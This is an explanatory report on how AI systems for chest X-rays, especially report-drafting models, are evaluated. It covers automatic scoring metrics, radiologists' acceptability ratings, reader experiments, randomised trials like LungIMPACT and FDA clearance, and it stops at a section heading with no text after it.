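The table gives Kendall's tau, which, ignoring ties, is the share of report pairs that the score ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. Positive values mean that reports with higher scores tend to have fewer errors. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) compared ReXVal reports on different films, in four groups of 50. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) compared only reports on the same film. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 624 drafts by three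 AI systems.

| Score | Method | ReXVal, different films | ReXVal, same film | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word overlap | 0.13 to 0.52 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| ROUGE-L | Word overlap | 0.54 to 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| BERTScore | Word meanings | 0.46 to 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| CheXbert | Extracted findings | 0.18 to 0.46 | 0.15 | −0.07 |
| RadGraph | Findings and relations | 0.41 to 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
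| GREEN | Language-model judge | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| CRIMSON | Language-model judge | 0.61 to 0.71 | 0.48 | – |

ROUGE-L performs almost as well as GREEN in the first column but no better than chance in the second. One likely reason is that reports on complicated films are longer and contain more errors. Schwartz and colleagues found a tau of 0.55 between a report's length and its error count when they mixed reports on different films. A score can therefore look good just by reflecting how complicated each film is, which doesn't help a hospital choose between two drafts for the same film.

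The weak results on AI drafts are more worrying, because those are the texts the scores are meant to evaluate. A tau of 0.18 means that GREEN ranked about 59% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties. Comparing only drafts of the same film barely helped, with GREEN at 0.20 and BLEU at 0.15. The scores may do worse on AI drafts because three drafts of one film differ in subtle ways, while another patient's report usually contains gross errors.

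The results also depended on the type of error. CheXbert tracked omissions fairly well on drafts of the same film (0.50). But even the best scores had no clear relation to the number of invented findings, wrong locations or wrong severities. A developer could therefore raise a system's score even if the system invented more findings.

### Weighting errors by severity

Counting errors treats a missed pneumothorax like a missed cervical rib, a harmless extra rib. Baharoon and colleagues worked with chest and heart radiologists on a set of weights: 1 for an urgent finding, 0.5 for one that changes care but isn't urgent, 0.25 for one that needs no action, and 0 for an expected or harmless one. The weight depends on the patient, so a calcified aorta counts as expected at 75 but not at 25. For drafts with more right than wrong, the CRIMSON score is

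(credit for correct findings − weight of invented findings) / total weight of findings in the reference.

A finding with a serious mistake in a detail, such as the wrong side, gets partial credit. Suppose the reference report describes an urgent pneumothorax and a nodule, weighted 1 and 0.5. Each of these drafts contains one error.

| Draft | CRIMSON score |
|---|---|
| Misses the pneumothorax | 0.33 |
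| Misses the nodule | 0.67 |
| Finds both but invents a moderate effusion | 0.67 |
| Finds both but puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side | 0.78 |

The ranking of errors is debatable. The formula penalizes a pneumothorax reported on the wrong side less than a missed nodule because the draft still directs the radiologist to the pneumothorax. That makes sense if a radiologist checks the film, but it is dangerous if nobody does. A draft that misses an urgent pneumothorax scores 0 when there is nothing else to find, while one that reports an urgent pneumothorax on a normal film scores −0.5, even though the miss could easily be worse for the patient.

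Baharoon and colleagues also wrote 30 test cases in which three radiologists agreed on how to rank the candidate reports. CRIMSON ranked all 30 correctly, GREEN 10, CheXbert 8 and ROUGE-L 2. However, the same team designed CRIMSON and the cases, several of which test features that only CRIMSON has, such as adjusting for the patient's age. CRIMSON's lead over GREEN in the same-film comparison by Schwartz and colleagues, a different team, is better evidence.

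Radiologists' judgements of severity are also hard to learn from. *ReEvalMed* (2025) points out that ReXVal records how many errors the radiologists considered significant, but not why.

### Blind preference

Researchers can also ask radiologists whether they prefer an AI report or a human one, without saying which is which. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model* (Hong, Ham and colleagues, 2025), the AI's report came first in 60% of rankings.

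The share of AI reports rated "equivalent or better" depends on how researchers treat ties. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a study in which at least half the raters judged the AI report equivalent to or better than the human report in 77.7% of cases from one dataset and 56.1% from another. Suppose the AI report is better in 20% of cases, equal in 50% and worse in 30%. The AI report is then "equivalent or better" in 70% of cases, but the human report is equivalent or better in 80%.

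The report a rater prefers may still be unsafe. In the study from the review, both the AI's and the clinicians' reports contained clinically significant errors. If both reports on a film miss the same tumour, the rater will still prefer one of them.

Blinding can also fail when the writing styles differ. A radiologist used to five-word reports will probably guess who wrote a 275-word one. In the emergency department study, one rater consistently gave MedGemma's long lists low marks for clarity.

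### Acceptability with and without edits

In acceptability ratings, radiologists judge whether they would sign a report. Hwang and colleagues tested KARA-CXR, a report-writing model from the Korean company Soombit.ai, in a study published in *Radiology* in September 2025. Seven chest radiologists rated reports on 1,539 people from an intensive care unit, an emergency department, health check-ups and a public dataset of outpatient X-rays, according to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026). The comparison with radiologists' reports excluded the intensive care patients.

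| | AI reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable as written or after minor revision | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Acceptable as written | 66.8% | 75.7% |
| Sensitivity for abnormalities that need follow-up | 81.2% | 59.4% |
| Specificity for the same abnormalities | 81.0% | 93.6% |

According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, the difference in the first row could easily be due to chance (P = 0.36), unlike the other three. The AI's reports needed minor revision more often, in about 22% of cases compared with 14%.

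Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have an abnormality that needs follow-up. At these rates, the AI's reports would miss 38 of them and the radiologists' reports 81. But the AI would also raise 152 false alarms, compared with 51 for the radiologists. Whether the fewer misses justify the extra false alarms depends largely on whether a radiologist checks the draft before it goes out.

Most of the raters did not consider the AI's reports reliable enough to replace radiologists' reports. Twenty chest radiologists surveyed by the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology were similarly cautious. They tried KARA-CXR and AIRead, another Soombit.ai product, on 60 films from their own hospitals, according to the blog post *AI 기반 판독문 생성* ("AI-based report generation"). Of the six clinical settings in the survey, they reached a positive consensus only on health screening, where they considered the drafts reliable,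 and appropriate to use if a radiologist validates each one.

### How an acceptable report can miss something

An average acceptability rate can hide many misses because most films in a typical set show few or no abnormalities. In the example of 1,000 people, the radiologists' reports missed 81 abnormalities. If the raters had rejected those 81 reports and accepted the rest, the acceptability rate would still have been 92%.

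Raters can also accept a report that misses a finding because they overlook it themselves. The emergency department study makes it possible to check for this because all 478 patients had a CT scan on the same day as the X-ray. Three chest radiologists rated the reports using the X-rays, and the researchers reviewed the CT scans afterwards. One researcher was from Soombit.ai, whose model AIRead was one of the five tested.

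AIRead did best. Raters judged its reports acceptable after at most minor revision in 84.5% of ratings, compared with 74.3% for the radiologists' reports. But AIRead's reports left out 395 findings in total, including 71 of the 112 nodules or masses on CT and 64 of the 202 pleural effusions. An average rater rejected about 74 of its 478 reports. If all the missed findings were in those 74 reports, each would have left out more than five on average, so many of the misses were almost certainly in reports that the raters accepted.

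Some of these findings don't show on an X-ray. AIRead and the radiologists both missed all 59 pericardial effusions (fluid around the heart), and a rater could reasonably accept a report that doesn't mention them.

A report that is acceptable "after minor revision" also needs someone to revise it. Only 58.2% of ratings for AIRead's reports were acceptable as written, compared with 43.5% for the radiologists' reports. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the figure for radiologists' reports was 75.7%. The patients, raters and report styles all differed, so acceptability rates from separate studies are not comparable.

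### When the reference report is incomplete

Scores that compare an AI draft with a radiologist's report have the same weakness as report-derived labels, because they assume that any finding the radiologist didn't mention is absent. If only the AI reports a nodule, the scores count it as invented, even if the nodule is real. CRIMSON's developers call any abnormal finding missing from the reference report a hallucination.

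In the emergency department study, AIRead's reports mentioned 138 of the 202 effusions found on CT, and the radiologists' reports mentioned 87. So AIRead correctly reported an effusion in at least 51 patients whose radiologist's report didn't mention one. Any score that used the radiologists' reports as the reference would have penalised AIRead each time. Training a system to raise that score would teach it to leave such effusions out.

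The radiologists' reports may have been unusually incomplete. They were very short, and during part of the study a doctors' strike left senior radiologists covering the emergency department on top of their usual work. But the problem arises wherever reports leave things out, as those in the American and British datasets do.

Schwartz and colleagues developed RadRef, a score that needs no reference report. A vision-language model, MedGemma-27B, answers questions about 69 possible findings on the film, and RadRef compares the answers with the statements in the draft report. On ReXVal, RadRef correctly ranked 73% of pairs of reports on the same film, about as many as GREEN, although it gave different scores to only 62% of pairs. In a separate test on 100 films, the agreement between RadRef's ranking of reports by omissions and the radiologists' ranking was a tau of 0.30. The tau between the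 two radiologists was only 0.39, which limits how well any score could do.

RadRef can detect a finding that the radiologist and the draft both left out, and hospitals can run it before any radiologist has written a report. But it relies on another AI, which can also miss findings. In the emergency department study, MedGemma's own reports mentioned only 2 of 9 pneumothoraces. The model may do better when asked about each finding directly, but if it misses the same pneumothorax as the drafting system, RadRef won't penalise the draft.

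### AI drafts in daily use

All of these studies judged drafts that no radiologist had edited. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied drafts in routine use at a 12-hospital American health system between November 2023 and April 2024. The AI drafted reports for X-rays of every part of the body, and radiologists could load the draft, edit it and sign it. Eight of the 14 researchers reported patents or patent applications.

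The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using a draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they started using drafts. About 82% were chest X-rays. Average reporting time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The margin of error on this 29-second difference was about 21 seconds. Radiologists who didn't use the drafts didn't change speed over the same period, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the result.

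However, the study wasn't randomised. The earlier X-rays were consecutive, while the later ones were only those where the radiologist used the draft. If radiologists tended to use drafts for straightforward X-rays, or when the draft looked right, part of the saving would come from that choice.

Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which half had been written with a draft. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy (P = 0.41) or text quality (P = 0.06). This rules out a large drop in quality but not a small one. If 5% of reports written without a draft contained a critical error, a comparison of 400 reports with 400 could easily miss a rise to 7%. Reviewers also disagreed with each other on about a third of the chest X-rays.

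Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of the others. The similar counts are reassuring only if errors get noticed, and a missed nodule may not be discovered for years.

### Unexpected pneumothoraces

Huang and colleagues also ran a silent trial that used the text of the drafts to look for unexpected pneumothoraces needing urgent attention. Among 97,651 X-rays, the final reports identified 33 such cases, and the system had flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 72.7% (95% confidence interval about 56% to 85%).

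Specificity was 99.9%, but so few patients had a pneumothorax that false alerts could still make up a large share of the total. The system raised 78 alerts, and the radiologist's report confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of them, though often it was already known or didn't need urgent action. The system still raised just over one alert a day, which is few enough for radiologists to check.

The alerts were ready about 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists typically notified the clinical team after about 24 minutes. In one case, an emergency department sent a patient home with a large pneumothorax that the first reading had missed, and called the patient back six hours later. An alert might have prevented that, but a silent trial can't show whether anyone would have acted on it.

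The sensitivity figure depends on the radiologists' final reports, so it leaves out any pneumothorax that they also missed. In the nine cases the system didn't flag, its drafts reported no significant pneumothorax. Radiologists described eight of the nine as small, suspected or uncertain.

The system was also tiny by current standards, with about 211 million parameters. Newer ones may well miss fewer cases.

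### Company evidence on Cognita CXR and First Read

Most public evidence on two of the best-known newer drafting systems comes from their makers. Hall reports that Mosaic Clinical Technologies, Cognita's parent, cites preliminary internal data in which radiologists worked 18% more efficiently with Cognita CXR and detected various findings 16% to 65% better. The detection figures are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. If they are relative improvements, 65% could mean detecting 33 nodules out of 100 instead of 20, or 3.3 instead of 2.

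Aidoc released more detailed results for First Read on November 30, 2026. Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports without knowing which ones involved First Read. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports that the reviewers found discrepancies that were probably clinically important in 3.3% of chest X-ray reports written with First Read and 4.8% of those written without it. That is 15 fewer reports with such discrepancies per 1,000, a relative reduction of 31%, which is the figure in the company's headline.

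This evidence is more persuasive than Cognita's figures because the study was large and the review was blinded, but Aidoc calls it preliminary. First Read may not have caused the difference, depending on how radiologists or cases ended up in each group. If more careful radiologists used it, or if it ran on easier films, the rates would differ even if the drafts had no effect.

Aidoc (2026) says that First Read is still investigational and that its breakthrough designation covers only four life-threatening findings, although the product analyses chest X-rays much more broadly.

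### Signing drafts too readily

Aidoc also lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much, among the known risks of AI-written reports. Errors are hard to notice in a polished draft. In the emergency department study, raters gave the language of Alibaba's Lingshu model good marks in 88% of ratings, compared with 78% for the radiologists' reports. But they found an unacceptable and clinically significant miss in 43% of the ratings of Lingshu's reports.

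Radiologists may also check less carefully as they get used to a system. In an experiment with five radiologists and 756 chest X-rays, reading time with AI drafts fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds during the study, and the share of drafts accepted without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The radiologists may have learned which parts of the drafts they could trust, or they may have become less critical. Researchers would have to check whether the radiologists also missed more errors to know which.

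In the study by Huang and colleagues, radiologists changed, added or removed about 31 words for every 100 in the draft report on a typical chest X-ray. These edits show that they read the text, but many may have been stylistic, and a radiologist can polish every sentence without noticing that the draft left out a pneumothorax.

In a hypothetical example, radiologists working alone miss 10 of 100 pneumothoraces, and AI-written drafts mention 73 of the 100 and leave out 27. With the drafts, the radiologists miss one of the 73. They do better overall than they did alone only if they miss fewer than 9 of the other 27. Those 27 are likely to be the hardest to see, and their drafts may state that there is no pneumothorax.

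Hospitals that use AI drafts could monitor this by having a second radiologist reread a random sample of X-rays without seeing the drafts. The sample should include many X-rays for which the first radiologist signed the draft unchanged, since that radiologist may not have checked the image properly.

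## Reader studies, randomised trials and regulatory approval

A correct AI draft report, mark or alert helps a patient only if a clinician sees it, believes it and acts on it in time, and the action is effective. The clinician also has to reject the output when it is wrong.

In an invented example, 100 patients have a lung cancer that their radiologist would miss without AI. Each row of the table shows how many patients remain after one more step, and which kind of study tests that step.

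| Step | Patients | Study that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI marks the cancer | 60 | Accuracy test against CT or later diagnosis |
| The radiologist sees the mark | 54 | Observation of the software in daily use |
| The radiologist believes it | 27 | Reader study with and without AI |
| The patient has a CT scan and treatment sooner | 22 | Randomised trial that records times |
| The patient lives longer or better | 5 | Randomised trial that records health |

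If the radiologist believes a false alarm, the patient may have an unnecessary CT scan and perhaps an unnecessary biopsy. A silent trial tests only the AI's output, not its effect on care, because clinicians never see that output.

### Reading the same films with and without AI

In a typical reader study, radiologists read a set of films twice, once with AI and once without, several weeks apart so that they forget the films. Because the same people read the same films, differences in reader skill and film difficulty largely cancel out, and a fairly small study can detect a modest effect.

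Most such studies find that AI helps, but less than the software's own accuracy would allow. AuntMinnie's *AI improves chest x-ray interpretation in real-world study* describes one in which AI raised radiologists' sensitivity from 57% to 63% for nodules and from 67% to 72% for pneumonia. The software alone detected 82% of the nodules and 89% of the pneumonias, so the radiologists closed only about a fifth to a quarter of each gap. Software also raises false alarms, so they were right to reject some marks, but they must have rejected or overlooked many correct ones too.

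AI may help doctors who are not radiologists more than it helps radiologists. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Nonradiology Health Care Professionals Significantly Benefit From AI Assistance*, found that AI helped junior doctors from other specialties detect important nodules much more than it helped radiology trainees. In an Australian study of emergency doctors, AI improved diagnostic accuracy by 5.9% overall and by 11.8% among senior resident medical officers, according to The Medical Republic's *AI boosts emergency doctors’ accuracy on chest x-rays*. Clinical decisions improved by only 3.2%, so some of the corrected readings probably wouldn't have changed what the doctor did next.

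These gains may not carry over to ordinary work, partly because researchers usually include a higher share of abnormal films than radiologists see in practice. In an editorial described in AuntMinnie's *AI-based CAD algorithm shows value in 'real-world' setting*, the radiologist William Auffermann says that nearly half the films in some studies are abnormal. He contrasts this with a health screening trial in which 1.1% of the films showed a nodule that needed action.

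Enrichment changes how far a radiologist should trust the software. If a system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and half the films show a nodule, 89% of its marks are correct and a radiologist who accepts them all will do well. When only 1.1% of films show a nodule, the share of correct marks falls to 8%. A radiologist who has to dismiss 11 false marks for every real one may start dismissing them without looking.

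Laboratory conditions also affect the results of reader studies. Readers know they are being tested, work without interruption, and can't harm a patient by making a mistake. They often lack the patient's history and earlier films, which could make AI look more useful than it is to a radiologist who has both.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The largest experiment on how AI changes radiologists' decisions found no average benefit for the two main findings it examined. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read films from 324 Stanford patients. The radiologists read some films alone and others with the patient's history, probabilities from Irvin and colleagues' CheXpert model, or both. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who had both the film and the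 history.

Most of the radiologists never saw the same film twice. Another 33 read each of their 60 films under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, and 35 more read 50 films without AI and then again with it. Reading without AI first ensures that radiologists form their own opinion before they see the AI's output, but this design can't separate the effect of AI from that of a second look. The main results were similar in all three groups.

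In the main analysis, which covered airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and mediastinum, the AI had an AUC of 0.85 and outperformed 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, they moved their own about 18% closer to them. But their answers came no closer to the specialists' on average, and they took 4% longer. Seeing the patient's history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

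The average did not change because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with AI when it gave a finding a very low probability, and worse when it gave an intermediate one. AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed the performance of those who had been confident, usually correctly, that the film showed no abnormality.

### Why extra information can make a reader worse

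A perfectly rational reader can't lose on average from seeing the AI's answer, because at worst the answer adds nothing and the reader can disregard it. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a given AI output is on films with the finding than on films without it. A rational reader has b and d equal to 1 and uses the likelihood ratio for films on which a radiologist has already seen the same signs. The researchers found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight (b below d) and wrongly treated its output as independent of what they had already seen.

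Suppose a radiologist notices a doubtful pale patch and puts the odds of consolidation at 0.8 to 1, a probability of 44%. The AI gives the film a high score because of the same patch. Across all films, such a score is three times as common with consolidation as without it. Among films where a radiologist has already noticed a patch like this, it is only 1.1 times as common, because the score mostly reflects information the radiologist already has.

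| How the radiologist uses the AI | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.8 to 1 | 44% |
| Combines it correctly (× 1.1) | 0.88 to 1 | 47% |
| Treats it as independent (× 3) | 2.4 to 1 | 71% |
| Treats it as independent but gives it half weight (× √3) | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |

In the last row, the radiologist is sceptical of the AI but still changes the answer from no to yes without good reason. So radiologists can underuse an AI on average but still be too easily swayed by it on particular X-rays.

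Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases are best left either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, depending on the AI's output. That is a bold conclusion to draw from 324 patients, which is too few to reveal rare but dangerous misses. The standard was also expert opinion, so an AI that repeated the specialists' mistakes would count as correct. The researchers add that many more cases would go to radiologists with AI if training could teach them to combine the AI's output correctly with their own judgement.

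The AI was also an older academic model that gave only probabilities, without marking anything on the film, so a better one might help more. The objection that the radiologists weren't trying is weaker, because they were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally reported the films.

### Who benefits, and what wrong output does

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of the same radiologists on 15 findings. They measured error as the gap between the probability a radiologist gave and the specialists' average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and grouped the readings by how wrong the AI was.

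| Error in the AI's probability | Change in radiologists' error with AI |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 points smaller |
| 20 to 40 points | 1.5 points larger |
| 40 to 60 points | 3.6 points larger |
| 60 to 80 points | 6.6 points larger |
| Over 80 points | 16.8 points larger |

Radiologists therefore did not reliably recognise bad AI output. Large AI errors were rare, with 371 readings in the last row and about 176,000 in the first, so they had little effect on the average. For the patients affected, though, radiologists performed considerably worse with AI than without it. The pattern did not hold for every finding, and it was reversed for pneumonia and consolidation.

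The direction of the AI's error also mattered. When the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too high, radiologists' error grew by 2.9 points, but when it was 20 to 40 points too low, their error shrank by 2.7 points. Perhaps the radiologists tended to overestimate probabilities when they worked alone, so a low figure from the AI moved their estimates closer to the specialists'. This doesn't mean underestimates are safe, because the measure gives no extra weight to missing a disease.

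The effect of AI on individual radiologists ranged from increasing their error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4 points. Their errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict who would benefit.

Yu and colleagues also found no significant association between radiologists' unassisted skill and their improvement with AI when they measured skill on one set of films and improvement on another. The association was strong when they deliberately used the same readings to measure both. That method is misleading because a radiologist who happens to do badly on the unassisted films will probably do better on the next reading with or without AI. AI will therefore seem to help weaker readers more.

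A newer analysis suggests that skill matters in combination with self-knowledge. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used data from all 227 radiologists and counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the specialists' average. Accuracy over the 15 findings was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it, or about one fewer error for every 13 films. (These figures are much higher than the 73% of correct follow-up decisions in the main experiment, probably because many of the 15 findings are rare and "no" is an easy answer.)

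Less accurate radiologists gained more from AI than more accurate ones whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more, which makes sense if they know when they need help. The second result is fragile, because it was not significant with two other ways of scoring the match, or in a group of 140 radiologists meant to approximate the one that Yu and colleagues studied.

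None of these experiments shows how trust changes over years of use. The best evidence on that comes from CT scans for blood clots in the lungs rather than chest X-rays. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an FDA-approved AI. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported at first, and 12% by the second year. Individual radiologists ranged from rejecting half to accepting nearly all.

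The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists had learned when the AI was right, or that they were checking less carefully. Agreement rates can't distinguish between these explanations. Patient mortality didn't change, which is somewhat reassuring, but few deaths would depend on a single disputed scan, so mortality is an insensitive measure of reading errors.

### LungIMPACT and the order of the queue

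LungIMPACT tested whether moving suspicious chest X-rays up the queue leads to faster diagnosis of lung cancer. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the results. Between July 2023 and December 2024, five NHS trusts (organisations that run hospitals) used Qure.ai's qXR on X-rays requested by general practitioners and other primary care staff. The analysis covers 93,326 X-rays from 86,945 adults.

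*Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* describes a trial that randomised weekdays at each site instead of individual patients, in blocks that covered five days per fortnight. On prioritisation days, qXR sent an alert to the radiology worklist for every suspected abnormal film so that staff could report it at once. On the other days it sent no alerts. Randomising patients would have put both groups in the same queue each day, where moving some films up would have delayed the rest and distorted the comparison.

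qXR analysed the films on both kinds of day, and whoever wrote the report could see its marks. The trial therefore tested only the alert.

| | With prioritisation | Without prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 45,987 | 47,339 |
| Median time to report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| Median time to CT | 53 days | 53 days |
| Median time to CT, scans within 14 days only | 8 days | 8 days |
| Median time to urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
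| Median time to lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Median time to start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Cancer stage at diagnosis did not differ significantly either. The time to CT (53 days) was longer than the time to diagnosis (44 days) because it included many scans unrelated to the X-ray. Woznitza and colleagues therefore also analysed scans within 14 days separately.

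The trial included 558 lung cancers, enough for its results to make a large benefit unlikely. The 95% confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer. A 17% reduction from 46 days is about eight days, less than the ten-day reduction the trial was designed to detect.

The alert saved 13 hours in a process that took more than six weeks. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, told NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre that "the bottleneck isn't the reporting", and pointed to later steps such as the CT and clinic appointments. England's recommended pathway includes a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray. Only 477 scans in the trial met that target, 241 with prioritisation and 236 without.

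An earlier trial suggests that faster reporting can shorten the wait for a diagnosis if the later steps are also fast. In the radioX trial (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022, *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*), a radiographer reported the film immediately, and patients with a suspicious film could have a CT scan the same day. The trial used no AI, and median time to diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days. The result is based on only 49 cancers, so the true effect could be much smaller. Two British before-and-after studies of AI also found shorter waits, but the hospitals reorganised their services at the same time, so the AI may have contributed little.

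Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals introducing chest X-ray AI for these patients should not include worklist prioritisation. The trial supports this well for services like the English one. They also suggest that a comparison of AI with no AI would probably show no meaningful difference in time to CT. This goes beyond their data, because every film in the trial had AI marks and so the trial can't show what the marks contributed.

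### Disagreements and cancers in LungIMPACT

The AI and the report disagreed on at least one finding in 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). Experienced radiologists and reporting radiographers reviewed 26,505 of these. The paper's abstract reports actionable findings in 6,750 cases (23.9%), but that number seems to include the 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed. The published breakdown adds up to 4,994 actionable cases, or 18.8% of those reviewed. More than 3,000 of the actionable cases were incidental findings for a general practitioner to follow up.

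The original report may already have included the actionable finding. A report could describe a tumour correctly and still count as a disagreement because the AI also called the heart enlarged. The researchers know of only a few definite reporting errors and are still studying the cases.

For the 558 patients with lung cancer, they also compared how the report and the AI had classified the film overall.

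| Report | AI | Patients with lung cancer | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

The AI might have helped some of the 53 patients in the third row if the reader had believed it. But "abnormal" here covers any abnormality, so the AI may have flagged something other than the cancer. Accepting every AI mark would also have added false positives. Among the reviewed disagreements, the reviewers confirmed 1,306 of the AI's nodules and rejected 5,783.

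The 33 patients in the last row waited longest. The researchers found them only by following patients until diagnosis, because comparing the AI with the report would not have identified them.

### Two randomised trials of AI-assisted reading

Trials that give AI to some readers but not others can show whether it improves detection. Two such trials from South Korea reached opposite results. *Conventional Versus Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Interpretation of Chest Radiographs* (Hwang, Goo and colleagues, 2023) studied emergency patients with acute breathing symptoms. *AI Improves Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs in a Health Screening Population* (Nam, Hwang and colleagues) studied people having health check-ups.

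| | Emergency patients | Health check-ups |
|---|---|---|
| People randomised | 3,576 | 10,476 |
| Readers | Trainee radiologists on duty | Three radiologists with 13 to 36 years' experience |
| Target | Any acute chest disease | Lung nodules large enough to need action |
| Reference standard | Medical records at least 30 days later | CT within three months |
| Detected with AI | 317 of 472 patients with disease (67.2%) | 31 of 5,238 people screened (0.59%) |
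| Detected without AI | 324 of 491 patients with disease (66.0%) | 13 of 5,238 people screened (0.25%) |

In the emergency trial, false positives were also about equally common with AI (19.3%) and without it (18.5%). The result doesn't rule out a useful benefit, though, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.70 to 1.49) is compatible with a sensitivity of about 58% to 74% with AI, if it is 66% without.

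The screening trial, like the study that found 209 cancers in Central and Eastern Europe, reports yield, which doesn't show how many cases were missed. Randomisation largely solves this problem because two random groups of 5,238 people each should have about the same number of nodules. A much higher yield in one group therefore means that its readers detected a larger share. If 1.1% of each group, or about 58 people, had an actionable nodule, the readers found just over half of them with AI and fewer than a quarter without it.

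The extra detections didn't bring more false referrals. Radiologists reported 122 films as positive with AI and 100 without, but each group had 56 false referrals. Nam and colleagues recorded eight malignant nodules in the AI group and none in the group without AI. Those eight patients may have benefited from earlier treatment, but the trial didn't measure survival, and some slow-growing cancers never cause harm.

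Several differences could explain why AI helped in only one trial. Check-up films are nearly all normal, so a radiologist's attention can drift, and people tend to overlook small nodules, which software marks well. Emergency patients have symptoms, so the reader knows what to look for. Their diagnoses came from the full medical record, so some of their diseases may not have been visible on the film. Each trial also took place at a single centre, and the screening radiologists knew which films came with AI.

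More randomised trials are under way or planned. A trial in Glasgow is testing the use of Qure.ai's software to prioritise X-rays, according to Woznitza and colleagues. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* is the protocol for a stepped-wedge trial of AI for general practitioners, in which groups of participants switch from usual practice to AI at different times until all use it. This trial will measure agreement with a consensus of expert radiologists, so a positive result would not show that patients' health improved.

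### What clearance in the United States shows

Regulators don't usually ask for trials like these. Most chest X-ray software reaches the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires the company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. This means that it has the same intended use and is about as safe and effective. The resulting FDA clearance applies only to the stated use.

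The evidence companies submit for clearance depends on what the software does. For software that reorders a worklist, they typically submit its sensitivity and specificity on a set of labelled films, plus the time it takes to send an alert. For software that marks findings for a reader, they typically submit a reader study showing that clinicians are more accurate with it. In the chain from output to outcome, clearance for prioritisation covers the first step, and clearance for detection usually reaches the third. Neither type of clearance requires evidence that patients get treatment sooner or live longer.

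LungIMPACT shows that software can detect abnormal films, send alerts promptly and shorten reporting times by 13 hours without speeding up any later step.

The labels used to calculate accuracy often come from radiologists too. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the FDA frequently accepts panels of experts as the standard for medical AI. This is practical because many findings have no definitive test, but a cleared product may miss the same things its panel missed.

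One can reasonably argue against requiring a randomised trial of every product. LungIMPACT took more than two and a half years from the first X-ray to publication, and the hospitals kept the same version of qXR throughout. A company that updates its software every few months could never finish a trial of the current version. But this argument is weaker against trials of a type of use, such as moving X-rays up a queue, than against trials of a particular version. Whether moving X-rays up a queue speeds up diagnosis depends more on the hospital than on small differences between products, so one good trial can inform decisions about many of them.

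The FDA has granted breakthrough designation to drafting systems from Harrison.ai, Aidoc and Cognita. This designation requires less evidence than clearance, and companies apply for it during development. The FDA grants it if there is a reasonable expectation that the device could diagnose or treat a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively than current care. The device must also meet a further condition, such as using novel technology or having no approved alternative. The company then gets more contact with FDA staff and priority review. The designation doesn't certify that the device is accurate, and the device must still meet the usual requirements for its route to market.

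### The European and British positions

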